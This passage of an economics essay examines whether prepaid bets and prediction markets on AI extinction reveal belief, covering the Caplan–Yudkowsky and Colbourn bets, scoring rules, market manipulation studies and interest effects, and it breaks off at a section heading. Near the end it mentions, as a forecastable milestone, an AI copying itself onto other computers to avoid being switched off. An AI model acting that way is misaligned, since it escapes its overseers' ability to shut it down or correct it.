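To see what accepting such a bet implies, suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and owes *k* dollars, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive in *T* years. Let *i* be the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and suppose that if she were sure to survive she would value a dollar in *T* years at 1/(1 + *i*)^*T* today. She thinks she will have to repay with probability 1 − *p*, so the promise costs her (1 − *p*)*k*/(1 + *i*)^*T* in today's money. She should accept only if this is less than the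 $1 she receives, which means

*p* > 1 − (1 + *i*)^*T* / *k*.

Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. With *k* at 2 and *T* at about 13 years, taking Yudkowsky's side made sense for someone who discounted at 2% only if they thought the chance of the world ending this way was at least 35%. At a discount rate of about 5.5%, the threshold falls to zero, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030.

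The terms define the outcome in unusual detail. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", and neither man can argue that the survivors live in a simulation or that a hidden AI has deceived them. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under his own control to end the world. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the debt, provided the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

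In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Caplan points out that this bet will double his money in less than four years, compared with nearly 13 for the first. Assuming a wait of 3.7 years, Colbourn's threshold is about 46% at a discount rate of 2% and 29% at 10%. If he saw no risk of extinction, the bet would make sense for him only at a discount rate of roughly 20% a year or more.

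The same threshold applies to Caplan, the optimist. He dismisses the idea of extinction by AI, but someone who gave it a 30% chance by 2030 and discounted at 2% would also profit on average from taking his side of the 2026 bet, if they trusted Colbourn to pay. So the bet shows that Caplan puts the risk below about 46%, as do most people who work on AI risk. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should turn down Colbourn's side.

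### "Just a loan"

The economist Scott Sumner raised the most damaging objection on the day Caplan announced the first bet. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" he asked. No loan is repaid if borrower and lender are both dead, so Yudkowsky had simply borrowed $100 from Caplan. Sumner still thought the exchange was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* also treats such a bet as a loan. In its ten-year example, $100 now for $200 later is a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end.

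Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at a real rate of 5%. For $100 in 2017, he would owe the bank $189 in 2030, compared with $200 to Caplan, and he would owe neither of them anything if the world ended. The bank would be the better deal whether he put the chance of doom at 1% or 90%. If the bank charged 6%, he would owe it $213, and Caplan would be the better deal whatever he believed. A pessimist who can borrow freely should therefore take the loan with the lower interest rate. His credence affects how much he should borrow in total, but not whether he should borrow from Caplan.

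Savings have the same effect as credit. Someone who owns shares can sell some and spend the money before extinction, which costs her only the return she would have earned. She has no reason to pay Caplan more than that return for the use of his $100. The threshold formula therefore works only for people who can't easily move money from the future to the present by other means, or who haven't thought of doing so.

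Yudkowsky had heard a similar objection to a market he proposed in 2007. People who expected an early apocalypse would receive gold every year until their date passed and then pay back twice as much. Robin Hanson, an economist who had long worked on prediction markets, replied that such bets would just reproduce interest rates, which mix people's beliefs about the future with their wish to have money sooner. In *Betting on Bad Futures*, a later discussion of Jones's proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that he should have just said "Oops."

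Neither Caplan nor Yudkowsky claimed that their 2017 bet measured much. Caplan called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", though he thought even a rate that high was far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, on a Go match and the American presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He had jokingly wondered how to exploit this, and decided to have Caplan bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that readers might infer something from the fact that survival to 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. People who cite the bet as proof that he was sincere, or that he expected the world to end by 2030, read more into it than he claimed.

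A bet with a much larger repayment would be harder to mistake for a loan. One reader of Caplan's announcement wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. Even if the payment were 30 years away and Yudkowsky discounted at 5%, he should have accepted only if he thought the chance of owing it was below about 4%. Few people are impatient enough to agree to a hundredfold repayment just to have the money sooner. But people could accept the bet for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky would accept because he expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, whereas someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would accept because they would never have to repay. The bet also identifies only people who are nearly certain they won't have to repay.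 Someone who expects an unaligned superintelligence to be created would refuse whether they put the chance of it destroying the world at 30% or at zero.

People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have a reason to take the pessimist's side. iter.ca treats extinction and an age of plenty as the same case for a borrower, because money is useless in both. Caplan's terms do require the borrower to repay if people survive into an age of plenty, but $200 would then matter little. Suppose an executive sees a 1% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 40% chance of such abundance that he wouldn't notice losing $200. At a 2% discount rate, he should have accepted the 2017 bet, because the two chances together exceed the 35% needed to break even. An observer might have concluded that he feared extinction, when he accepted mainly because of his hopes for abundance.

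### Asking for an exact number

A single prepaid bet can at best show that a credence is above or below some threshold. In principle, a sponsor could find the exact number by offering a menu of them. The speaker names a probability *r*. She receives *b*(*r* − *r*²/2) today and owes *b* × *r* if people are still alive on the agreed date. Leaving aside discounting for a moment, she expects to gain

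*b*(*r* − *r*²/2) − (1 − *p*)*br* = *b*[*p*² − (*r* − *p*)²]/2.

The last term is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers her gain otherwise, so the menu is a proper scoring rule that pays before the outcome.

With *b* at $10,000, a speaker who names 10% receives $950 now and will owe $1,000. If she names 50%, she receives $3,750 and will owe $5,000. The menu works like a series of small loans on worsening terms. Near 0%, promising one more dollar brings in almost a dollar today. By 10% it brings in 90 cents, and by 50% only 50 cents. A speaker who thinks she has a 90% chance of having to repay should keep promising more until another dollar would bring in less than 90 cents, so she should name 10%. A sponsor who is sure the world will survive, and is in no hurry for his money, would expect to profit from the scheme.

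Unfortunately, the speaker also has to wait for the date, and her impatience affects her answer just as fear does. If she values a dollar on that date at *d* today, assuming she lives to see it, then her best choice is

*r* = 1 − *d*(1 − *p*).

The table gives the result for a ten-year menu.

| Credence in extinction | Best answer at 2% a year | Best answer at 5% | Best answer at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
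| 0% | 18% | 39% | 61% |
| 1% | 19% | 39% | 62% |
| 10% | 26% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 59% | 69% | 81% |

A person who thinks extinction is impossible and discounts at 10% names a higher number than one who gives it a 50% chance and discounts at 2%. At a given discount rate, raising the believed chance of extinction from 1% to 10% changes the number by only three to seven points.

The sponsor could work out her credence from her answer only if he knew her discount rate very precisely. Suppose she names 45%. Her credence is about 18% if she discounts at 4%, about 10% at 5%, and about 1% at 6%. It varies this much because a steady risk of extinction has the same effect on her answer as a higher discount rate. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is a little over 1% a year, so someone who believes in that risk behaves like someone who sees no risk but has a discount rate about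 one percentage point higher.

A control group, like the Adventists in the study of Camping's followers, can't show whether one named author discounts at 4% or 6% over a decade.

The sponsor might instead let the debt grow at the market rate of interest, so that a speaker who discounts at that rate would answer honestly. But a speaker who could earn more than the market rate, or who was short of cash, would still seem to fear extinction. The menu also doesn't offset outside rewards. Exaggerating by 20 points on the $10,000 menu costs $200 on average, much less than the author who earns $1,000 a point would gain.

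### Colbourn's €10,000

The largest well-documented prepaid bet on AI extinction between two named people began in June 2024, between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had become sceptical of that work and now preferred to help farmed animals. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom from it was about 90%, so Grilo thought a bet with him would raise money for animals.

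Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses in January 2028. When they made the bet, his choice was The Humane League, an animal charity. The two men typed their full names under the terms as informal signatures, and Colbourn put up no collateral. The bet is still running.

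At a 5% discount rate, Colbourn should have accepted only if he gave extinction before 2028 at least a 40% chance. Grilo describes Colbourn's median date for extinction as a little after January 2028, so he seems to have been above that threshold. This is about as close a match between a stated belief and a prepaid bet as anyone has produced. But Colbourn also said he expected his risky investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the same period if the world survived. Someone who expected that should take the bet even if they had no fear of extinction, because the investments would more than cover the repayment. One commenter remarked that such a person is really betting on high returns to capital rather than on doom.

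The same commenter pointed out that a pessimist gains from any prepaid bet only by consuming more before the end, so she has to spend the money in time. Colbourn met this condition in a sense, because PauseAI received the €10,000 at once and could use it to try to prevent the catastrophe. But a pessimist who spends everything will have nothing left to repay with. Another participant argued that someone who expected the end within four years would have little reason to keep his promise. Colbourn answered that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that burning the commons for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger.

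Collateral would reassure the optimist, but it can take away the pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose Colbourn had locked €20,000 in an account until 2028 in return for Grilo's €10,000 donation to PauseAI. He could instead have given PauseAI €10,000 himself and kept the rest to spend. PauseAI would have received the same amount, and Colbourn would have been €10,000 better off whether or not the world ended. One participant attributed this argument to Yudkowsky and agreed with it. A fully secured bet makes sense only if the pessimist wants to keep using the security until the end. In the discussion of Jones's proposal at Econlib, the commenter gwern gave the example of a house. The owner needs somewhere to live before the apocalypse, and a mortgage lets him have both the house and the money.

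Colbourn looked into using a house as collateral, but he had been told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Escrow would tie up his funds, and a blockchain contract would need collateral worth far more than the debt in case cryptocurrency prices fell. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved, but he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it.

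This uncertainty makes the bet weaker evidence of belief, because a person who may not repay is risking less. Grilo calculated that he would break even if he received 60% of the money, since his savings would otherwise have grown by about 20% after inflation. Likewise, a borrower who discounted at 5% and expected to repay only 60% of what he owed would be getting an ordinary loan at a fair price, and could accept it without believing in any danger. Nothing suggests that Colbourn planned to default, and Grilo knew enough about him to count on 90% of the benefit. But an observer needs to share that trust before treating Colbourn's acceptance as evidence of a 40% credence. A reader of Caplan's first announcement noticed a related problem in Yudkowsky's case, which is that a borrower's credit may be worse the more firmly he believes in doom. Lenders will therefore offer the most sincere pessimists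 the worst terms.

A second agreement was meant to be easier to enforce. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports that he gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. They wrote the agreement as a deed promising a gift because doubts about enforcement were putting other people off, though bruce did not claim that the deed was certain to be enforceable. The discussion under his post ends in March 2025, so it doesn't show whether Colbourn paid the first instalment.

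Colbourn got better terms this time. If he thought the danger was the same every month and did not discount, accepting made sense if he put the chance of catastrophe by January 2028 at 41% or more. With a 10% discount rate, the threshold fell to 23%. The bet also defines catastrophe more broadly, so a war that killed 90% of humanity would release him from this debt, though he would still owe Grilo and Caplan if he survived.

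### When publicity is part of the payoff

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Colbourn's bet with Grilo, argued that it was a bad bet for Colbourn on his own assumptions. He said Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and the lender might lose his collateral.

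By that account, he could have raised the money more cheaply with a loan. At a steady 10%, a loan of €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by January 2028, compared with at least €20,000 under the bet. If he thought he had an even chance of living to repay, he was giving up about €2,900 on average. Part of this was the price of borrowing without collateral, but he wrote that his "major motivation is signalling", or putting his money where his mouth was. He hoped the attention would persuade at least one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He also thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028.

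These motives change what the bet can show about his credence. Suppose the publicity is worth *g* to the pessimist for each dollar she receives. The threshold becomes

*p* > 1 − (1 + *g*)(1 + *i*)^*T* / *k*.

At a 5% discount rate, Colbourn's threshold in the Grilo bet falls from 40% to 22% if the publicity was worth €3,000 to him, and to zero if it was worth €6,700. In his $250 bet with Caplan, publicity worth about $170 reduces the threshold to zero, and most authors would pay more than that for a mention on a widely read blog. His view of PauseAI also lowers the threshold. Someone who gave extinction only a 10% chance, but thought the next few years of campaigning would determine whether it happened, could reasonably promise €20,000 later to get PauseAI €10,000 now.

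One critic in the thread thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a matter of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes that publicity for a cause will make up for the loss. Another participant agreed that such bets make it harder to learn what people think from how they bet. Colbourn answered that he did not expect to lose, because he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay and had high hopes for his investments. He was defending the bet as a financial decision, but he also gave observers two more possible explanations for it.

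The bet is still informative despite the publicity, because it costs a sincere pessimist less than a pretender. At a 5% discount rate, €20,000 in January 2028 is worth about €16,700 today to someone who is sure of being alive then. A pretender who saw no danger and meant to pay would therefore lose about €6,700 on the bet, whereas someone who gave extinction a 50% chance would gain about €1,600. If we are confident that the publicity was worth less than €6,700 to Colbourn, and that he wasn't counting on exceptional investment returns, we can conclude that he put the chance of extinction well above zero. For Caplan's $250, the pretender's loss would be about $170, which rules out very little. In 2017, a reader of Caplan's first announcement complained that the stakes were trivial compared with the bettors' incomes over the period.

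Colbourn gave the same reason for wanting a large bet. He said a smaller sum would not have had the same impact, because Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet already existed. He said he would go up to $250,000 and sell a rental house to pay if necessary. Someone pretending to share his view would lose about $168,000 on a bet of that size under the terms of the Grilo bet. He had hoped to bet against an "e/acc" (effective accelerationist), someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and regards his fears as nonsense. Most of the offers he described came instead from effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about AI is common. One of them, a self-described "AI-concerned" person, volunteered to bet against him. This was consistent, since a person can be very worried about AI and still think there is a good chance that Colbourn will be alive to pay in 2028.

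## Prediction markets on AI catastrophe

Colbourn had trouble finding an opponent and persuading strangers that he would repay them. A prediction market solves both problems, because an exchange brings the two sides together and holds their money until the outcome. It sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if a stated event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" shares in an AI catastrophe cost 10 cents, people with money at stake don't necessarily think the chance is 10%.

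Nobody can collect on extinction in a prediction market either, so this discussion assumes for now that the event is a disaster that kills many people but leaves the exchange operating and its customers able to collect.

### How trades become a price

The big real-money exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of standing offers. Suppose Ana offers to buy "yes" shares at 8 cents and Ben offers to sell them at 12. No trade happens until Chloe, who thinks the chance is 20%, accepts Ben's offer. She pays 12 cents, Ben puts up the other 88, and the exchange holds the dollar and pays it to whichever of them turns out to be right. The best offers are a cent or so apart in a busy market, but in a quiet one the only offers might be to buy at 2 cents and sell at 30, and the midpoint of 16% would not be any trader's estimate.

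Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way to trade when nobody else is around. A sponsor publishes a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current number with her own. She then receives what the logarithmic scoring rule pays for her number, and hands over what it pays for the number she replaced. If she moves the probability from *p* to *r*, her profit is

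*b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not,

where *b* sets the scale in dollars. Someone who will trade only once, and values a dollar equally in both outcomes, does best to move the number to her own credence. Someone who will trade again may prefer to mislead the others first, as Ban showed for this kind of payment.

Traders normally see this *logarithmic market scoring rule* as a shop that always has shares to sell. Let *Y* and *N* be the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares on the shop's books. In the form given in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), the shop keeps a running total,

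*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)),

and a buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of one more "yes" share is

*e*^(*Y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)).

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the sponsor wants the market to start at 5%. She enters 2,944 "no" shares on the books and no "yes" shares, which sets the price of a "yes" share at 5 cents. To raise that price to 20 cents, a trader has to buy 1,558 "yes" shares. The purchase raises *C* from $2,996 to $3,168, so the trader pays $172, or about 11 cents a share.

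Each trader settles up with the previous one, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last, however many people trade. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives her maximum loss as *b* ln *n* for *n* outcomes that start at equal probabilities. For a yes-or-no question on our scale, that is $693. If she starts the market at 5%, she could lose almost $3,000, but only if the catastrophe happens.

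### Whose belief is the price?

In *Catastrophe markets*, the historian Jamie Pietruska writes that a price of 75 cents means three-quarters of the participants are betting on the event. This isn't true in general, since one rich trader can outweigh many small ones, but it holds in the model analysed by Manski (2004) in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*.

In Manski's model, traders care only about expected winnings, so each spends their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a "yes" price of 10 cents, a dollar buys ten "yes" shares or 1.11 "no" shares. The exchange needs equal numbers of each, so for every dollar spent on "yes", traders must spend nine on "no". If rich and poor traders hold the same mix of beliefs, then 10% of traders put the chance above 10% and 90% put it below.

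We can therefore infer from the price how many traders hold beliefs above or below it, but little about how far those beliefs are from it. At a price of 10 cents, 90% of traders might think a catastrophe is impossible while the rest put its chance just over 10%, making the average belief about 1%. Or 90% might put the chance just under 10% while the rest are certain of catastrophe, making the average about 19%. In general, for a price π, the average belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 2 cents, that range is 0.04% to about 4%.

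Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's objection something of a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict events well, which Manski doesn't dispute. That is a fair reply if we want a forecast, but Manski's objection still matters if we want to know what people believe.

The result is less alarming if traders dislike risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, assume that the value of money to each trader rises with its logarithm. A trader with wealth *y* and credence *q* then buys

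*y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

If traders bet to maximize their expected log wealth, the market price settles at the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, because that is where "yes" and "no" purchases balance. Suppose nine traders have $1,000 each and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while a tenth has $91,000 and puts it at 30%. Their unweighted average belief is 4.8%, but a "yes" share that pays $1 will trade at about 27.5 cents.

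When Wolfers and Zitzewitz modelled traders with other attitudes to risk, the price usually stayed within about a percentage point of the average belief if beliefs spanned ten points. The gap grew when beliefs were further apart, and was largest for prices close to zero or a dollar. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe, which Colbourn has put at 90% and Grilo at one in ten million a year. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumed that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, which isn't true of an engineer who buys "yes" shares to insure her holdings in AI companies.

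Traders may also differ from other people. Manifold, a site where users create and trade their own questions, is popular with effective altruists. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites an informal survey in which most users said they were aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement. Worry about AI is common in both groups.

Could we learn more from one named speaker's holdings? Rearranging the last formula gives

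*q* = π + π(1 − π)*x*/*y*,

where *x* is the number of "yes" shares she holds. If she has 1,000 of them at 10 cents, her credence is 19% if she regards $1,000 as her whole fortune for this purpose, and 10.1% if it is $100,000. So we need to know her finances as well as her position. We also need to know about her other accounts. She could announce her 1,000 "yes" shares and quietly buy 1,000 "no" shares at 90 cents under another name. The two purchases together cost $1,000 and pay back $1,000 whatever happens, so apart from fees and the wait she has bet nothing.

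### Money locked up for ten years

Suppose a trader is certain that no AI catastrophe will happen in the next ten years. She expects a "no" share to pay $1 at the end of that time, but she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The most she will pay for the share today is therefore 1/1.04¹⁰ dollars, or about 68 cents. She will not correct a "yes" price unless it is above 32 cents, even though she thinks "yes" shares are worthless.

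The table gives the highest "yes" price that such a trader would leave alone.

| Time until the exchange pays | If she needs 2% a year | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 years | 9% | 18% | 38% |
| 10 years | 18% | 32% | 61% |
| 25 years | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Until 2100 | 77% | 95% | 99.9% |

The wait deters buyers of "yes" shares too. If a trader's credence is *p* and a dollar on the payment date is worth *d* to her today, she will buy "yes" when its price is below *pd* and buy "no" when the "yes" price is above 1 − *d*(1 − *p*). The second formula also gave the best answer on the menu of prepaid bets, where impatience could be mistaken for fear for the same reason. She will not trade at prices in between. If the wait is ten years and she discounts at 4% a year, a credence of 10% means she will ignore any price from 7 to 39 cents.

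The delay leaves the price wherever it was last put by someone careless or someone with a stake in the price, but doesn't push it up by itself. If a sponsor opened a ten-year market at 30%, traders who needed a 4% annual return would leave it there as long as their credences were all between zero and 44%. A newspaper could then report that the market price implied a 30% chance of catastrophe, even though no trader had expressed a view.

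Traders can sell their shares before the market resolves, which gives them another motive to buy. A trader who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, but expects the public to become more frightened, could buy "yes" at 10 cents today and sell at 20 next year. Strange Loop Canon argues that financial markets in general reward people whose unusual view later becomes popular. The trader's purchase would be evidence of what she sincerely believes about public opinion.

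### Interest, loans and play money

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Pietruska notes that Kalshi, an American exchange, advertises an interest-bearing portfolio. Suppose the winner of our ten-year bet also received 4% a year on the whole dollar. A trader who wanted a 4% return and was certain of survival would pay up to a dollar for "no", and the price of "yes" would fall to zero. An equally certain trader who could earn 6% elsewhere would pay only about 83 cents for "no", and so would have no reason to bet against "yes" at 17 cents.

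She also has to trust the exchange to survive for ten years. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a new currency, Sweepcash, that users could redeem for dollars. It abandoned them on 13 February 2025 and suspended trading in most of them the same day.

Loans go further, because they let a trader use her money elsewhere while she waits. Manifold has at times lent users part of what they had tied up in open positions. Suppose a trader buys "no" at 80 cents and gets an interest-free loan of 64 cents against it. She has only 16 cents at stake, and if no catastrophe happens she will have 36 cents after repaying the loan, a return of about 8% a year compared with 2% without the loan. But the lender now bears most of the risk. If the catastrophe happens, everyone who borrowed against "no" shares will owe money at the same time, and many will have lost the borrowed money on other bets.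 In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson discusses the related problem of letting people use old bets as collateral for new ones while making sure they can pay.

A site that issues its own play money can lend it freely without risking bankruptcy. Users can't put the currency in a savings account, so they lose less by leaving it in a long-running market, though they still give up the chance to use it in other markets. When Rasooly and Rozzi studied Manifold, its main currency, Mana, cost a dollar for 100 units, and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate but could not cash them in. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut the charitable value of Mana by a factor of ten. Within a week, the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold as people hurried to give at the old rate. A trader who had committed Mana to a market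 until 2035 would have had to sell quickly and donate the proceeds or lose nine-tenths of their charitable value.

Rasooly and Rozzi report that Manifold's prices have been about as accurate as those of real-money sites, so play money can produce good forecasts. But play money is a much weaker test of sincerity, since a speaker who loses all her Mana, Manifold's play currency, may have lost very little real money.

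### The price of a headline

A speaker who wants the public to think a catastrophe is likely can buy a higher price. Under the logarithmic rule, moving "yes" from 5% to 20% costs

*b* ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17*b*

if the event doesn't happen. That is the $172 in the earlier example. If it does happen, she makes a profit of *b* ln 4, or $1,386. Should she privately believe 5%, her expected loss is therefore only $94, exactly what the ordinary logarithmic rule would charge her for the same lie. If the event is extinction, she can ignore the winnings and treat the $172 as an advertising bill.

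Suppose the author who earns $1,000 for each percentage point of alarm also earned $1,000 for each point she added to the market price. She could spend $172 to raise the price by 15 points and earn $15,000. The sponsor would need to set *b* at about $87,000 for the trade to cost her as much as it earned her, and could then lose about $260,000 if the catastrophe happened.

Other traders can reverse the author's trade and gain what she loses. But a trader who pushes the price back from 20% to 5% has to spend $1,386 on "no" shares to make a profit of $172. If the market pays out within a year, that is a return of 12%, and someone will probably take it. If it pays out in ten years, the return is about 1.2% a year. Even the first "no" share, at 80 cents, would then yield only 2.3% a year, so traders who need 4% won't buy any, and the price will stay at 20%.

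In an order book she would have to buy up every offer to sell below 20 cents, which could cost a few dollars in a quiet market and millions in a busy one. Even then, observers would find it hard to tell why she was buying. In October 2024 an anonymous trader bet about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the American presidential election on Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency, and many people suspected the trader of trying to make Trump look like the favourite. The trader, a Frenchman, later told The Wall Street Journal that he only wanted to make money and had commissioned his own polls. He won tens of millions of dollars, so his explanation is plausible, but a very rich person trying to make Trump look more likely to win could have made the same trades.

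### Nudging 817 markets

Economists used to think that the effects of market manipulation fade quickly. In a 1998 experiment at a racetrack, Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them shortly before the race, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a test closer to our case, using 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about AI, that they picked on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought "yes" shares in a random third of the markets until the price had risen by five percentage points, bought "no" shares in another third until it had fallen by five, and left the rest alone.

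The gap between the two manipulated groups began at about 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. Because the direction of each manipulation was random, the manipulation must have caused the gap. Traders reversed 33% of the change within a week in markets where the number of traders was above the median, compared with 17% in other markets. They also seemed to reverse more of it when Metaculus, a forecasting site, carried the same question, which gave them another forecast to compare with the price, although that difference might be due to chance.

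Rasooly and Rozzi also ran the experiment with real money, moving 110 of the short-lived Sweepcash markets by four points each at an average cost of $15.72. Six days later, prices were still higher in the markets where they had bet "yes", though the gap had narrowed.

The researchers think manipulation can last because traders learn from prices. In their simulations, traders with fixed opinions and limited money reversed about 40% of a five-point rise. When traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, they reversed none of it. People who feel they have no good way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe are likely to adopt the market price.

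Markets on AI catastrophe are probably easier to manipulate than the ones in this study. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would settle after 2025 because very long-running markets are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledged that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by five points, so the most popular questions about AI may be harder to shift than the typical market they chose. But a market can exceed that limit and still be cheap to move. Under Manifold's basic pricing rule, the site keeps a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and holds the product of the two quantities constant. In a market that opened at 50% with 1,000 of each and later fell to 5%, anyone could have raised the price to 20% for 271 Mana, or $2.71.

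### Can manipulators improve the price?

The main counterargument is that manipulators attract better-informed traders. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a market in which one trader wants to push the price to a target. The others know he is there but not what his target is. On average his target has no effect on the price, because they allow for it. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more money an informed trader can make by trading against him, so people have more reason to become informed and the price can become more accurate. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* goes further and concludes that a real-money market should improve as more rich and powerful interests try to manipulate it, citing two laboratory studies as confirmation.

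In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast the value of an asset from its market price alone. The prices helped the outsiders but reflected only part of what the traders knew. When the researchers gave some traders a stake in the outsiders' forecasts, those traders tried to influence the forecasts by moving prices.

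These findings don't contradict those of Rasooly and Rozzi, who moved prices at random in markets where other traders didn't know about the manipulation and had little to gain from discovering it. Markets on AI catastrophe meet one of Hanson and Oprea's conditions, because some speakers would like a high price and others a low one, so traders can't be sure which way a manipulator would push. But someone must also be able to learn the true probability and profit from knowing it. In a laboratory, some traders already know something about the asset's value, and the experimenter reveals that value the same day. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI in 2036, and correcting a wrong price may earn less than a savings account. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that manipulation of thin markets on terrorism could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".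 His warning applies better to markets on AI catastrophe than to the election markets on which prediction markets have built their reputation.

Even if Hanson and Oprea are right that a manipulator can make the price more accurate, he does so by losing money to people who disagree with him. The price then reflects their beliefs, and we can't infer his from his trades.

### What people can trade

The large exchanges concentrate on events that end soon and are easy to check. Traders exchanged about $7 billion on Polymarket in 2024. In early 2026, Pietruska found contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi on whether a Category 5 hurricane would hit the United States before 2027 and whether a huge earthquake would strike by the end of June. Bets on the Los Angeles wildfires had passed $1.2 million by mid-January 2025. AI was among Polymarket's featured categories in February 2026, but a typical contract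 is a bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. American law also lets the regulator forbid contracts on war, terrorism and similar events if it thinks they are against the public interest, and this could cover several of the ways AI might kill people.

Questions about extinction are mostly on sites without cash prizes. Manifold users have traded on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, and on the same question for 2100. Buyers of "yes" can never collect, so any price above zero must have a cause other than the expected payout. Buyers may want to express an opinion or hope to sell to someone more worried, and traders who think the price is too high may not want to tie up their Mana to correct it. Yudkowsky created a Manifold market that avoids part of the problem by asking what the reason will be if artificial general intelligence turns out all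 right. Traders can collect if it does, but they are betting on explanations, so the prices don't show how likely a good outcome is.

Forecasters on Metaculus state probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading shares. One series of questions asks whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100 and, if such a catastrophe happens, whether AI will be the main cause. Multiplying the two answers gives a probability of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors who can score the forecasts. But Metaculus will score the second question only if the catastrophe happens, and it may not score the first until 2100. Strange Loop Canon says that forecasting on Metaculus when everyone will die is a good start, but not enough to count as acting on the belief.

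We would most like to know the beliefs of traders who work for AI companies. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Insiders may know about launch dates and company announcements days ahead, which gives them an advantage in markets on those events, but such bets don't show whether they fear the technology. A researcher who had seen alarming test results could bet on a disaster, but she would have to do it anonymously to keep her job. Even if her purchases moved the price, the public would not know that the buyer had reason to be afraid.

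## Using earlier events in place of a distant outcome

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and a trader who must wait ten years for her money has little reason to correct a wrong price. A common suggestion is to use earlier events instead. People who disagree about what AI will have done by 2100 may also disagree about 2028, for example over whether an AI will be able to copy itself onto other computers and avoid being switched off. They could bet on that question, or forecast it under a proper scoring rule, and settle the result in 2028. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an early plan for such research, called for new forecasting tournaments that would hold people accountable for their short-term accuracy.

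### How far one event moves the odds

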